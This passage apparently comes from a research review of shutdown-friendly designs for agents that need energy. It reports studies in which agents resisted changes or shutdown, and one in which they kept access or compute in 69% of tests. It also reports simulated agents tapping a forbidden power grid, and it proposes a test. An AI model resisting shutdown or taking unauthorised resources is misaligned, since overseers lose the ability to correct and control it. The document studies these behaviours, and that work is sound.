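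Pihlakas relies on the agent being at rest instead of on a special score. An agent whose needs are all satisfied has no strong reason to prevent people from giving it new targets, and people could slow it down gradually instead of switching it off at once. But an agent often still has unmet needs when someone has to stop it. Pihlakas lists as an open problem how to get agents to accept new targets without resisting or manipulating people, and the details still need testing. The *BioBlue* results are another reason for caution, because the models kept consuming long after they had reached their targets.

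### Leaving the charger to people

The third design gives people control of the agent's energy. A robot that only a person can recharge will stop unless somebody decides to keep it going. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of default makes a difference. When agents had to carry out a change themselves, they tried to protect themselves in 30% of tests, and 82% of those attempts succeeded in blocking the change. When the change would happen unless they interfered, they tried slightly more often (35% of tests), but fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

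However, the design encourages the agent to find another supply. Many agents in Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation tapped the forbidden grid when power was scarce. Of all the kinds of decision Zhang and colleagues tested, they found the most self-preservation when they asked agents to give up access or computing power. It occurred in 69% of those tests, and all 15 models showed it at least once.

Neither experiment used an agent trained to need energy that only people could provide. A suitable test would train one group of agents with such a need and another with only a time penalty, then give both groups access to a charger they aren't authorised to use. It would also need to schedule a shutdown when some agents are fully charged and others nearly empty, to see whether low charge makes them more likely to interfere with it.
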